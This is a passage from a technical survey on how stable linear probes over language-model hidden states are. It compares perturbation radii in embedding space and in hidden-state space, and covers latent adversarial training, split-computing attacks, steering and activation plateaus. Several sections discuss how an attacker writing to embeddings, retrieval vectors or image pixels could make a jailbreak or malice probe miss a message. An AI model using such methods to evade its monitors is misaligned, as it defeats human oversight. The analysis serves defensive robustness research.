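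Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof considers a position whose vector is zero. All its logits are then equal, so its output is an average over the positions it attends to, and the rate at which that output changes with the position's own vector includes the variance of the vectors it attends to. In one dimension, with inputs 0, R and −R and all attention parameters set to 1, that rate is 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describes dot-product attention as locally Lipschitz but not, in general, globally Lipschitz.

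In practice, normalisation keeps attention's Lipschitz constant finite, because it limits the vectors that enter attention to some length R. For such inputs, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens, and that some inputs reach this rate at realistic lengths. In the extreme case, many positions put nearly all their weight on one token. A change to that token then appears at each of them, and the combined length of n equal copies is √n times the length of one. A probe that reads a single position gets only one copy from that layer, though later layers can bring the other copies into that position.

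They also measured the constant on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT, an older language model, and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, it grew roughly as n^(1/4), so sixteen times as many tokens doubled it. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n. They think this is because longer inputs also had longer normalised vectors, so R rises with n.

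Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a local bound that takes the actual attention weights into account:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ m)

Here ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, J is the Jacobian of one attention head, P holds its attention weights, X its inputs, and A combines its query and key matrices. The factor m measures how strongly the weights respond to the logits at the most responsive position. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights at a position, the response there is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 0.5 when two tokens share the weight equally, 0.02 when one token has 99% and another has the rest, and 0.005 when 200 tokens have equal weights. Yudin and colleagues found this bound tighter than the earlier ones on a large image model, but they did not test language models. The bound also describes only a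 single input. In the two-token head above, m is tiny before the perturbation, but a perturbation of length 0.55 still moves more than a third of the weight.

Tracking the whole set of possible vectors through the model gives tighter bounds than multiplying constants. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, let every entry of every input vector in GPT-2 small vary by up to 0.001 and tried to certify that the token each attention head weights most stays the same. After two of the model's twelve layers, they certified 27% of 96 cases, all from one text. A search for counterexamples found none in 62.5% of the cases, so the true share of stable cases is between 27% and 62.5%. Simpler set-based methods certified 22% and 4%. The 27% figure depends partly on an error term for layers beyond the first, which they estimated by sampling, with a safety factor.

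Guarantees are exact when everything between the embeddings and the score is linear. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) trained a toy toxicity classifier that reads token embeddings one at a time and multiplies its internal state by a fixed matrix at each step. Without a constraint, the matrix could stretch the state by a factor of up to 1.091 per token, which compounds to about 260 over 64 tokens. Training that kept the factor just below 1 raised the share of correctly classified comments that Thapliyal could certify against changes of 0.001 per entry from 0.3% to 25.7%.

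The guarantee covers only the paper's toy classifier, not its jailbreak detector. One of the paper's baseline probes can also be certified, so Thapliyal's claim that no probe offers certification isn't quite right. This baseline is a logistic regression on the average of a prompt's token embeddings, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.998 on 200 prompts. If each entry of every embedding can change by up to ε, each entry of the average can also change by up to ε, so the L∞ formula for linear probes gives the baseline an exact radius.

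### Small balls and real text

All these radii describe a continuous ball around the token embeddings, but edits to the text change the embeddings in discrete steps. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour. The smallest L∞ distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. They certified at an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, so every ball contained only the original token embedding, and the guarantee doesn't cover even a single typo that changes a token.

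Larger models also have widely separated tokens. *LLaCO* (2026) compared 4,096 sampled tokens with the rest of the vocabulary in each of eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average cosine between two token embeddings was between 0.016 and 0.030, which is close to a right angle. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so swapping one token for an unrelated one changes the embedding by about 140% of its length. Related tokens can be much closer. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some pairs are close enough for a swap to stay within the certified radius in embedding space, while other swaps exceed it.

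Thapliyal compared radii with the distances that edits produce in the toy classifier's embeddings. The smallest radius reported, 0.0001 per entry, was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms. Even a radius as large as the typical typo distance would match typos poorly, because the ball lets every position change at once, while a typo usually changes one word. Typos and paraphrases can also change the number of tokens, and the ball excludes those that do at any ε because it fixes the number of vectors.

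Zhang and colleagues saw the difference in an experiment on two attention heads of BERT-tiny. Within a ball of 0.002, both heads passed every stability check. They then replaced the ball with a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. The share of cases in which they could certify the most heavily weighted token fell to 43–57% for one head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the sentence.

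Conversely, a perturbation inside the ball that flips the probe's output may not correspond to any real message. A small embedding radius is therefore weak evidence that users can evade the probe by typing, but much stronger evidence that an attacker who can write to the embeddings can evade it.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested whether the embeddings around individual tokens in several open models lie on a smooth surface, where short steps would lead from a word to its near-synonyms. The tests frequently rejected this hypothesis. The layout differs from token to token, and according to the paper, prompts that contain the irregular tokens should get less stable responses.

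The gradient is still useful for choosing text edits, as in HotFlip. If e₃′ is the embedding of a possible replacement for "rules", and g₃ is the part of Jᵀw for position three, the predicted change in the score is g₃·(e₃′ − e₃). But a step of relative size 140% is usually far outside the region where the linear estimate is accurate, so the only way to know a substitution's effect is to run the model on it.

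### Swapping tokens compared with changing vectors

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much more a person can control a model's output by setting vectors than by choosing tokens. The goal was to make Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters and vectors of 512 numbers, continue a random text with specific, randomly chosen tokens. Controlling one output token with a 50% success rate took about 8 replaced input tokens. At the same success rate, changing one token's vector just after the embedding layer controlled about 24 output tokens, or one for about every 21 numbers in the vector.

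Fort explains this by counting the available choices. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 provides about 15.6 bits of control. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each provides 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many. If control over the output depended only on the number of bits, vectors should be 525 times as effective as tokens, but the measured ratio was about 200. Tokens gave more control per bit, since determining one bit of output took about 8 bits of token choice but about 22 bits of vector. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

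The vector experiments covered eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort calls the number of input bits needed per output bit remarkably constant. It was 15 to 25 within the Pythia family, though one of the other models needed 49. The theory also predicts more control per token in models with longer vectors, but this held only roughly. One vector fixed about 128 output tokens in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and 105 in the 2.8-billion one, which has longer vectors. Attention evidently carries such changes across many tokens. In the smallest Pythia, putting up to about 100 unrelated tokens between the changed vector and the output made no visible difference, and with 2,000 in between, one vector still fixed about 8 tokens.

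Fort set no limit on the size of the changes and suggests studying size-limited ones in later work, so the figures don't show what a small ε can do. They also concern generated tokens, not a probe's output. They do support the view that a fixed vocabulary severely restricts an attacker, which is why Fort calls tokenization "a very powerful defense".

Some systems lack part of that protection, and Fort names two types. Certain retrieval systems encode documents as vectors and pass these to the model without turning them back into tokens, so whoever controls the retrieval pipeline also controls the vectors. Retrieval systems that paste documents into the prompt as ordinary text are not exposed in this way. In multimodal models, an image encoder converts a picture into vectors that sit among the text's token embeddings. A user who uploads a picture controls these vectors only through its pixels,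 but can change pixel values in much finer steps than words.

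## Why stability to input changes and stability to hidden-state changes are different properties

Adding each vector of length up to ε to a message's token embeddings produces a set of hidden states, the image of the embedding ball. The image contains h, the hidden state of the unchanged message, but it is rarely a ball centred on h. A probe is stable to these embedding changes if the whole image lies on one side of its threshold, and stable to hidden-state changes of a given size if the whole ball of that radius around h lies on one side. Because the image and the ball around h are different sets, a probe can be stable to either kind of change without being stable to the other.

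For small ε the image is close to an ellipsoid, because the Jacobian J stretches the ball by different factors in different directions. In the running example, the score is 3 above the threshold and the weight vector w has length 0.5, so the hidden-state radius is 6 whichever way w points. Suppose J stretches by a factor of 40 along one direction of the hidden space and 1 along all the others. An embedding ball of radius 0.15 then becomes an ellipsoid that extends 6 from h along one axis and 0.15 along the rest. If w points along the long axis, the score just reaches the threshold at the ellipsoid's tip, so the embedding radius is 0.15. If w points along a short axis, changes within the same ball lower the score by at most 0.075, and the embedding radius is 6, provided the linear estimate holds that far.

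At larger ε, the image no longer has a simple shape. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) plots the true image for a network with only two inputs and two outputs, which is small enough to sample the inputs densely. A convex outer boundary followed the true shape closely, but such boundaries get looser as ε grows. Dense sampling is impossible with thousands of dimensions, so researchers have to bound the image or search it.

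### The implication that holds

Write r_h for the hidden-state radius, r_in for the input radius (here, the embedding radius), and suppose that F stretches distances by at most L. Then

r_in ≥ r_h / L

If an embedding perturbation η is shorter than r_h/L, the hidden state moves by at most L‖η‖, which is less than r_h. By the definition of r_h, a change that small can't alter the verdict. So any η that alters the verdict must have length at least r_h/L.

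The argument also works for nonlinear probes, and L only has to hold for input changes up to length r_h/L. The transformer certificate in the previous section is the special case r_h = |s − t|/‖w‖₂. It guarantees little because the provable L is very large.

The inequality can be rearranged as r_h ≤ L · r_in, so a measured embedding radius puts an upper limit on the hidden-state radius but no lower limit. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) makes a related point about splitting a network in two. Because Lipschitz bounds multiply, combining robust parts can produce a robust network, but a network can also be robust without each part being robust.

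### Two toy cases

Suppose the input is a single number x and the hidden state is F(x) = (x, 0). A probe with weights (1, 10), b = 0 and a threshold of 0 then gives a score of x. At x = 1, the input has to fall by 1 to reach the threshold, so the input radius is 1. The hidden-state radius is 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.1. The shortest change to the hidden state that reaches the threshold is about (−0.01, −0.1). Nearly all of this change is in the second coordinate, which is 0 for every input.

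Replacing the weight 10 with a larger number k leaves both L and the input radius at 1, but the hidden-state radius, 1/√(1 + k²), shrinks toward zero as k grows. Therefore, no formula based only on L and the input radius can guarantee a positive hidden-state radius.

Now let F(x) = (100x, 0), with weights (1, 0) and x = 0.1. The hidden state is (10, 0) and the score is 10, so the hidden-state radius is 10. But x only has to fall by 0.1 to bring the score to zero, so the input radius is 0.1. Since L is 100, the guaranteed input radius is r_h/L = 10/100 = 0.1, which equals the actual radius.

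Comparing each radius with the length of the vector it applies to distinguishes the two cases. Under F(x) = (100x, 0), each radius equals the full length of its vector, so the hundredfold difference between the radii is only one of scale. Under F(x) = (x, 0) with weights (1, 10), the input radius is 100% of the input's length, but the hidden-state radius is only about 10% of the hidden state's length. Rescaling the whole hidden state can't remove this difference, because it comes from the second coordinate, which changes to the input don't affect.

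In a transformer, some combination of embedding changes can probably move h slightly in almost any direction, because even a short message's embeddings contain several times as many numbers as h. But some directions may require much larger embedding changes than others. If F(x, y) = (x, 0.001y), the input is (1, 0) and the weights are again (1, 10), the input radius is still very close to 1 and the hidden-state radius to 0.1. An input change can now move the second hidden coordinate by 0.1, but y has to change by 100.

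A weak converse holds for such maps. If every hidden-state change of length d can be produced by an embedding change of length at most d/m, then r_h ≥ m · r_in. In this example m is 0.001, so an input radius of 1 guarantees a hidden-state radius of only 0.001.

### Both places measured in one network

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, measured a small network's sensitivity to changes in both its word embeddings and its hidden state. Robustness is one of the properties they audit to assess whether an artificial agent's symbols have the meanings they should. The network reads commands such as RED NORTH and outputs a point on a plane. RED stands for a landmark at (8, 8) and NORTH adds one to the second coordinate, so the correct answer is (8, 9). A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes the word embeddings in order, updating a hidden state of 64 numbers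 after each word. A linear readout then computes the two coordinates from the hidden state, much as two linear probes would.

The readout's operator norm, the most it can stretch any vector, is 1.680. A hidden-state change of length 0.5 can therefore move the output by up to 0.840, whatever the command. Quigley and Maynard tried 256 random changes of the same length, which moved the output by 0.095 on average, about a ninth of the maximum. The hidden state has 64 dimensions, which suggests a similar factor of √64 = 8.

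For changes to the embeddings, they computed the Jacobian of the GRU and readout together for each of the eight two-word commands. At radius 0.5, the 90th percentile of the estimated worst-case shifts was 0.240. They compared the results with an illustrative limit that the output may move no further than the length of the perturbation. The hidden-state figure of 0.840 exceeds the limit of 0.5, while the embedding figure is within it.

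The hidden-state figure is exact, but the embedding figure is a first-order estimate. Quigley and Maynard note that a guarantee at radius 0.5 would require a bound on the estimate's error. The true worst case would exceed the limit only if it were more than double the estimate. The comparison also uses the same radius for embeddings and hidden states, which may have very different lengths.

The output moves by up to 1.680 per unit of change in the hidden state and about 0.48 per unit of change in the embeddings. The GRU shrinks embedding changes, turns them toward directions that the readout hardly uses, or does both. Many such directions exist because a readout with two outputs ignores at least 62 of the 64 dimensions. The published norms also imply that the readout responds to one of the remaining two about three times as strongly as to the other. The norms don't show how much of the gap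 comes from shrinkage and how much from direction.

The audit counts an answer as correct if it lies within 0.5 of the target, so these slopes can be converted into stability radii. For RED NORTH, the network's answer is 0.062 from the target, so it can move another 0.438 away before it fails. No hidden-state change shorter than 0.26 can make it fail, but a change of length 0.30 in the right direction will. By the linear estimate, an embedding change would need a length of roughly 0.9 to do the same.

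Checking ordinary commands could not have revealed this difference. Quigley and Maynard point out that two networks can agree exactly on every unperturbed expression and still differ in robustness, because that agreement doesn't constrain their behavior anywhere else.

### Hidden layers that look fragile

Kumari and colleagues studied image classifiers that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on worst-case changes to their input pixels. They cut each network after a chosen layer and used projected gradient descent to attack the remaining layers directly. On CIFAR-10 and their other datasets, the remaining layers were less accurate under attack than the whole network was under pixel attack. Accuracy under these attacks generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then rose again in the last layers.

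The result depends on how far the hidden layer was allowed to move. Kumari and colleagues set the limit for layer i from the shift that pixel attacks cause there:

εᵢ ∝ average over test images of ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x_adv)‖∞

where hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i for image x, and x_adv is the attacked version of x. The paper states only that εᵢ is proportional to this average and doesn't give the constant.

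Even with a constant of 1, the rule can allow much larger changes than a pixel attack produces. Suppose a layer has 1,000 entries, and a pixel attack moves ten of them by 1 and the rest by 0.05. The shift has an L∞ norm of 1 and a Euclidean length of about 3.5. Under the rule, an attack on the hidden layer may move all 1,000 entries by 1, for a length of about 32, with the sign of each change set to do the most damage.

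Part of the fragility therefore comes from geometry. If the hidden-layer box contains every hidden state that the allowed pixel changes can produce, then every successful pixel attack produces a hidden state in the box that causes the same error. Worst-case accuracy at the hidden layer then can't exceed worst-case accuracy at the pixels, however well the network was trained. An average shift doesn't guarantee that every image's box is large enough to contain all those states, so accuracy isn't certain to be lower at the hidden layer in these experiments. But lower accuracy there is weak evidence of a defect that pixel attacks could exploit.

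Their Latent Attack tested more directly whether small pixel changes can produce damaging hidden states. It finds a damaging change at a hidden layer, then searches for a pixel change that reproduces it. On CIFAR-10 it left 47.46% accuracy, almost the same as the 47.41% left by ordinary projected gradient descent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was slightly stronger, leaving 90.78% compared with 92.52%. These results are from the layers where the attack worked best, which were the first or second. If small pixel changes could easily reach the most damaging hidden states, one would expect the Latent Attack to do far better than an ordinary pixel attack, unless its search for pixel changes often failed.

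Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered the estimated rate at which the whole network's output changes near the test images. The estimates showed no such pattern for the parts of the network after a cut. They were made by adding noise, so they probably miss the directions in which the output changes fastest.

A probe fitted to an adversarially trained model may not be as robust as the model itself. Adversarial training protects the directions that the model's own output depends on, but the probe adds a new weight vector, which can depend on different directions. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) found that the robustness of a classifier using the hidden representations of such image models depends on which combinations of features it selects.

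Hardening the later layers can still help against pixel attacks. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on a mixture of worst-case pixel changes and worst-case changes to one hidden layer, and called the method latent adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture gave the hidden-layer loss 80% of the weight. They compared it with the same amount of further training on pixel attacks alone:

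| Dataset | Accuracy under pixel attack, pixel training only | Accuracy under pixel attack, hidden-layer training added | Ordinary test accuracy, before → after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 87.27% → 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 60.38% → 60.94% |
| SVHN | 54.58% | 60.23% | 91.88% → 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 91.83% → 89.86% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 94.21% | 98.40% → 98.38% |

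Replacing the worst-case hidden changes with random Gaussian noise gave 46.99% on CIFAR-10, so disturbing the layer alone was not enough. A single-step search for the hidden change gave 48.83%. The figures in the table come from the best-performing layer for each dataset, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit, though choosing among four layers at random still gave 53.50% on CIFAR-10.

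A later test confirmed most of the gain. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of four different attacks succeeds. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model with hidden-layer training from a reported 53.04% to 49.12%, and that of Mądry and colleagues' model from 47.04% to 44.04%, which reduced the lead from 6.0 points to 5.1.

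The gain is consistent with the inequality r_in ≥ r_h/L. Training the later layers to tolerate larger hidden changes raises r_h, which raises the guaranteed input radius as long as the earlier layers don't amplify changes more than before. Researchers have since applied latent adversarial training to language models, with different aims and different limits on ε.

### Hidden layers that look sturdy

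Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023; not the group that certified attention heads in GPT-2) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*. In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting hidden representation to a server, which runs the rest. The threat is a man-in-the-middle attacker who intercepts the transmission and alters the representation without detection. This attacker doesn't need to find a pixel change that would produce the altered representation. The same would be true of anyone who could alter hidden states being sent to a probe on another machine.

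For a small MNIST classifier, Zhang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the pixels and on the output of the second convolutional layer, using the same L∞ limit for both:

| ε | Accuracy, pixels attacked | Accuracy, hidden layer attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.68% | 98.89% |
| 0.05 | 78.64% | 88.63% |
| 0.08 | 13.54% | 52.26% |
| 0.10 | 1.22% | 20.58% |

A modest difference in scale accounts for the large gap at ε = 0.10. Attacking the pixels at ε = 0.04 left 88.79% accuracy, and attacking the hidden layer at 0.05 left about the same. Across the range, a hidden-layer attack needs about 1.3 times the pixel ε to do equal damage. Multiplying the layer's outputs by 0.7 and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by 0.7 would leave every classification unchanged but reverse the comparison at equal ε.

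On ImageNet photographs, the gap between attacks on pixels and attacks on hidden states was wider and grew with depth. At ε = 0.003, less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, pixel attacks on VGG16, a standard image classifier, succeeded 98.8% of the time. The same search succeeded 50.3% of the time on the first of the network's five feature maps, 22.3% on the third and 6.5% on the fifth. At ε = 0.015, the rates for these three maps were 98.5%, 93.5% and 35.2%, so only the last feature map remained hard to attack. ResNet152, a much deeper network, showed a similar pattern, with a 7.3% success rate at the last feature map.

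Zhang and colleagues tried ten attack methods on one version of ResNet152, and all ten succeeded more often on pixels than on the hidden layer. Some of these methods test the hidden layer poorly. Square Attack, for example, fails mostly because it searches only a restricted family of changes. On the first feature map of VGG16 at ε = 0.015, it succeeded 22.1% of the time, while projected gradient descent succeeded 98.5% of the time.

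The L2 attacks limited the mean squared change per entry to ε, so a perturbation could have an L2 norm of at most √(ε × number of entries). For the same ε, a hidden representation with one sixteenth as many entries as the image could therefore be perturbed only a quarter as far.

This perturbation budget favours smaller representations, but it can't explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results on compression. Adding a bottleneck layer with 12 channels to ResNet152 made attacks on the hidden representation less successful. Cutting the bottleneck to 3 channels halved the allowed L2 length of the perturbation, yet attacks succeeded more often in nearly every test. The smaller bottleneck also reduced ordinary accuracy from 77.47% to 70.01%. They conclude that robustness depends on both the number of dimensions and how well the compressed network performs.

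### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of ε alone can change whether the input or the hidden layer looks weaker. Kumari and colleagues scaled the hidden-layer limit to the shift that a pixel attack produces there, while Zhang and colleagues used the same ε for both. If the layers amplify the change, a pixel attack with ε = 0.01 moves some hidden entries by much more than 0.01, and a direct attack on the hidden layer limited to 0.01 can't reproduce that shift. If the hidden-layer limit were large enough to allow every shift the pixel attack can produce, the hidden layer could not appear more robust than the input in either study.

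The two groups also used different networks. Kumari and colleagues started with classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks but not hidden-layer attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers without such training. Tiny pixel changes almost always fooled these classifiers, so a hidden layer could easily be more stable. Neither group applied both ways of setting ε to the same network, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

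Kumari and colleagues found that accuracy under attack recovered in the last layers. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the last feature map was by far the hardest to attack, plausibly because few layers remain to amplify a change made there.

Another option is to search only the hidden states that input changes can produce. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) adopts a layerwise training method that comes close to this. The method passes the input ball through the network as a convex region, described by a centre and a matrix of allowed directions, and searches that region for damaging points at each hidden layer. The region still includes some hidden states that no allowed input produces, because ReLU units have to be approximated. But unlike a ball, it follows the directions in which the earlier layers move the hidden state.

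### A theorem about equal distortion

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that attacking a hidden layer is less effective than attacking the input "with same level of distortion". The proof uses mutual information: I(Y;T) is the amount of information that a hidden representation T carries about the correct label Y. They measure distortion by the information about Y that is present in the picture X but missing from T. When T depends on Y only through X, this equals

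I(X;Y) − I(Y;T)

Let X_adv be an attacked picture, T′ the hidden representation it produces, and T_adv a hidden representation that the attacker changed directly. Equal distortion then means

I(X_adv;Y) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T_adv)

Attacking the picture can't add information about the label, so I(X_adv;Y) is at most I(X;Y). It follows that I(Y;T′) is at most I(Y;T_adv), which is the theorem.

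The comparison between pixel attacks and hidden-layer attacks depends mostly on how equal distortion is defined. Suppose a clean picture carries 3 bits about its label. A pixel attack reduces this to 2.5 bits, and the layers lose another 0.3, leaving 2.2. The definition counts only the 0.3 bits lost in the layers as the pixel attack's distortion and ignores the 0.5 bits lost in the picture. A hidden-layer attack with equal distortion may therefore remove just 0.3 of the original 3 bits, leaving 2.7. If the layers already lose 0.3 bits from a clean picture, a hidden-layer attack that changes nothing meets the equal-distortion condition.

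A hidden-layer attack that removed 1 bit would leave 2 bits, less than the pixel attack left. This result wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the two attacks would no longer cause equal distortion. The theorem contains no ε, and attacks with equal ε can cause different amounts of distortion. Zhang and colleagues present the experiments as support for the theorem, but the experiments don't test it because they held ε equal rather than distortion.

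Mutual information is also a poor measure of a fixed classifier's accuracy, because it measures what the best possible decoder could recover, including one built after the attack. Suppose an attacker moves every malicious hidden state into the unflagged region and every benign one into the flagged region. The deployed probe would be wrong every time, but a new probe with the verdicts reversed would make no mistakes, so the hidden states still carry all the information about the label.

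The MNIST experiment shows a similar separation. At a pixel ε of 0.10, the classifier was right only 1.22% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, yet all five estimates of the mutual information were well above zero. Two of the estimators gave upper bounds too loose to be informative in absolute terms. At ε = 0.01 they gave about 10 and 27, while a choice among ten digits can carry at most 3.3 bits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates don't give exact values and rely on the trend that all five share.

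The proof also assumes that the perturbation carries no information about the label beyond what the picture contains. An attack program that is given the correct label can violate this assumption when the picture is ambiguous.

Their theorem on compression has a similar gap. It starts from a bound on the error in estimating mutual information from a limited number of samples, then assumes that an attack reduces the information to the lower end of that bound. The resulting formula depends on the size of the representation and the number of samples, but again not on ε, so it predicts the same damage for perturbations of any size.

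### Hidden states that text can produce

Even a small ball around a token embedding maps to some hidden states that no text produces. There are only countably many texts, so the hidden states they produce form at most a countable set of points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study steering, which adds a chosen vector to a hidden state. They prove that, for standard architectures with smooth activation functions and randomly initialised weights, a randomly chosen steering vector has probability zero of producing a hidden state that some text also produces. The result extends to ordinary training.

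Mishra and colleagues prove the same for the most common kind of steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of prompts. A vector can still be chosen to produce a reachable hidden state. If h and h′ come from two different prompts, adding h′ − h to h gives exactly h′. In that case, they prove that the steered run and the real run that produced h′ almost surely diverge at the next token. This divergence doesn't affect a probe that reads only the position where the two runs coincide.

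An exact match between a steered hidden state and a reachable one is a stricter test than a probe's stability requires. Like the reachable hidden states, the fractions are countable. A randomly chosen real number has probability zero of being a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorems therefore allow every steered state to have a reachable one very near it, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. They also leave out the effects of rounding to limited precision, although a model with 4-bit weights behaved the same way in their experiments.

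For short texts, the reachable hidden states must be sparse because there are too few possible messages to fill the space. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows only about 10¹⁰²¹ messages of 200 tokens. In 4,096 dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³. So even if all the messages' hidden states lay inside one ball, almost every point in it would be more than half a radius from the nearest hidden state. But this describes typical points, and an attacker needs only one reachable hidden state on the unflagged side. Many benign messages have hidden states there, but it is difficult to find one whose text still carries out the attack.

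Experiments by Mishra and colleagues give some sense of how far steered hidden states are from those that tokens produce in three small chat models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states one position at a time, by trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the match. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered hidden states but failed at the first token on steered ones, for every model and prompt they tried, because no token produced a hidden state close enough to the steered one.

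Even under strong steering, the nearest token was still usually the original one. The steered hidden states had moved into a gap near their starting points without approaching the hidden states of other tokens. The search covered only prompts of the same length. In a separate test, the researchers placed up to 64 worked examples before the prompt, and adding more examples moved the hidden states further from the steered ones. These tests don't rule out a closer match among all possible texts.

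Distances between real prompts provide a rough comparison. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) compares pairs of prompts that contain the same worked translations but use different separators, such as an arrow or a colon. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between hidden states at the separators was 0.69 after the first layer, 1.63 halfway through the model and 4.20 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B, the corresponding distances were 0.21, 1.06 and 2.35. Hidden states often get longer with depth too, so the relative distances may not have grown. These figures also don't set a minimum distance for the probe of David and colleagues, because it always reads the same token, while the separators in these pairs were different tokens.

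## What the rest of the model does with a perturbed hidden state

Adding δ to the hidden state that a linear probe reads changes the probe's score by w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. The later layers don't affect this score, but they do affect the model's reply. A perturbation can therefore flip the probe's classification without changing the reply, if the later layers cancel it. A perturbation orthogonal to w leaves the score unchanged but can still change the reply.

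In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) used a single vector to steer Llama 3 8B Instruct toward refusal. They applied it only at the first token of the model's response to "Why is the sky blue?", and the model refused to answer. A probe for malice at that position would have given the same score with and without the steering if its weights were orthogonal to the steering vector.

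A model can keep giving the same answers while its hidden states are still perturbed. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight open models two sentences and added noise to every attention and MLP output while the model processed one of them. They then asked the model which sentence was perturbed. In a separate test, they instead asked an easy comprehension question, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of noise strengths at which it answered at least 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and still located the noise more often than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, this range was a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.010 per entry. At the upper end, the noise added to one attention or MLP output at one token has a length of about 0.64. The models located the noise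 slightly better when it was added only in the first third of the layers than when it was added in all of them, so the later layers had not erased its effects.

### Activation plateaus

In many models, a small change to an early hidden state barely affects the output, but a somewhat larger one changes it abruptly. Researchers call the range where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

A rotation turns the hidden state h by an angle θ without changing its length:

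h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u

Here u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to h, made by removing the part parallel to h from the direction of interest. The hidden state moves a distance of 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), which is 41 for a length of 60 and an angle of 40 degrees. Keeping the length fixed ensures that the response comes from the change of direction and not from an unusually long or short vector.

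In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated hidden states early in GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts. They measured the effect on the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. The KL divergence barely changed until hidden states were rotated about 40 degrees in random directions. This plateau disappeared when they started from random vectors instead of real hidden states.

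The 5.7 degrees that can flip the example probe is for the worst-case direction, while the 40 degrees is for random directions, so the two angles can't be compared directly. A random move of length 41 would change the example probe's score by only about 0.5 × 41/64 ≈ 0.3, a tenth of its margin. The difference between the model and a linear probe is that the probe's score changes in proportion to the distance moved along a straight line, while the model's output stays nearly flat and then jumps.

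Interpolation moves the hidden state A of one prompt toward the hidden state B of another. If G is the rest of the model, from the changed hidden state to the last layer, the response is

d(λ) = ‖G(A) − G(A + λ(B − A))‖₂

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, computed this curve at 50 values of λ, changing the hidden state after the first layer at the last token position. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For two prompts that differ only in the last word, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in", the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. Janiak and colleagues call the areas around such flat stretches stable regions.

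On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jump was steeper in larger models. A randomly initialised OLMo model gave a nearly straight line. The curve sharpened during training, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. In Qwen2-1.5B, changing the hidden state after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

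For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that both hidden states probably lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by d(1), its value at B, so its shape doesn't show whether the total change was large or small. The curve could also be straight if neither point had a plateau around it. The contrast was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

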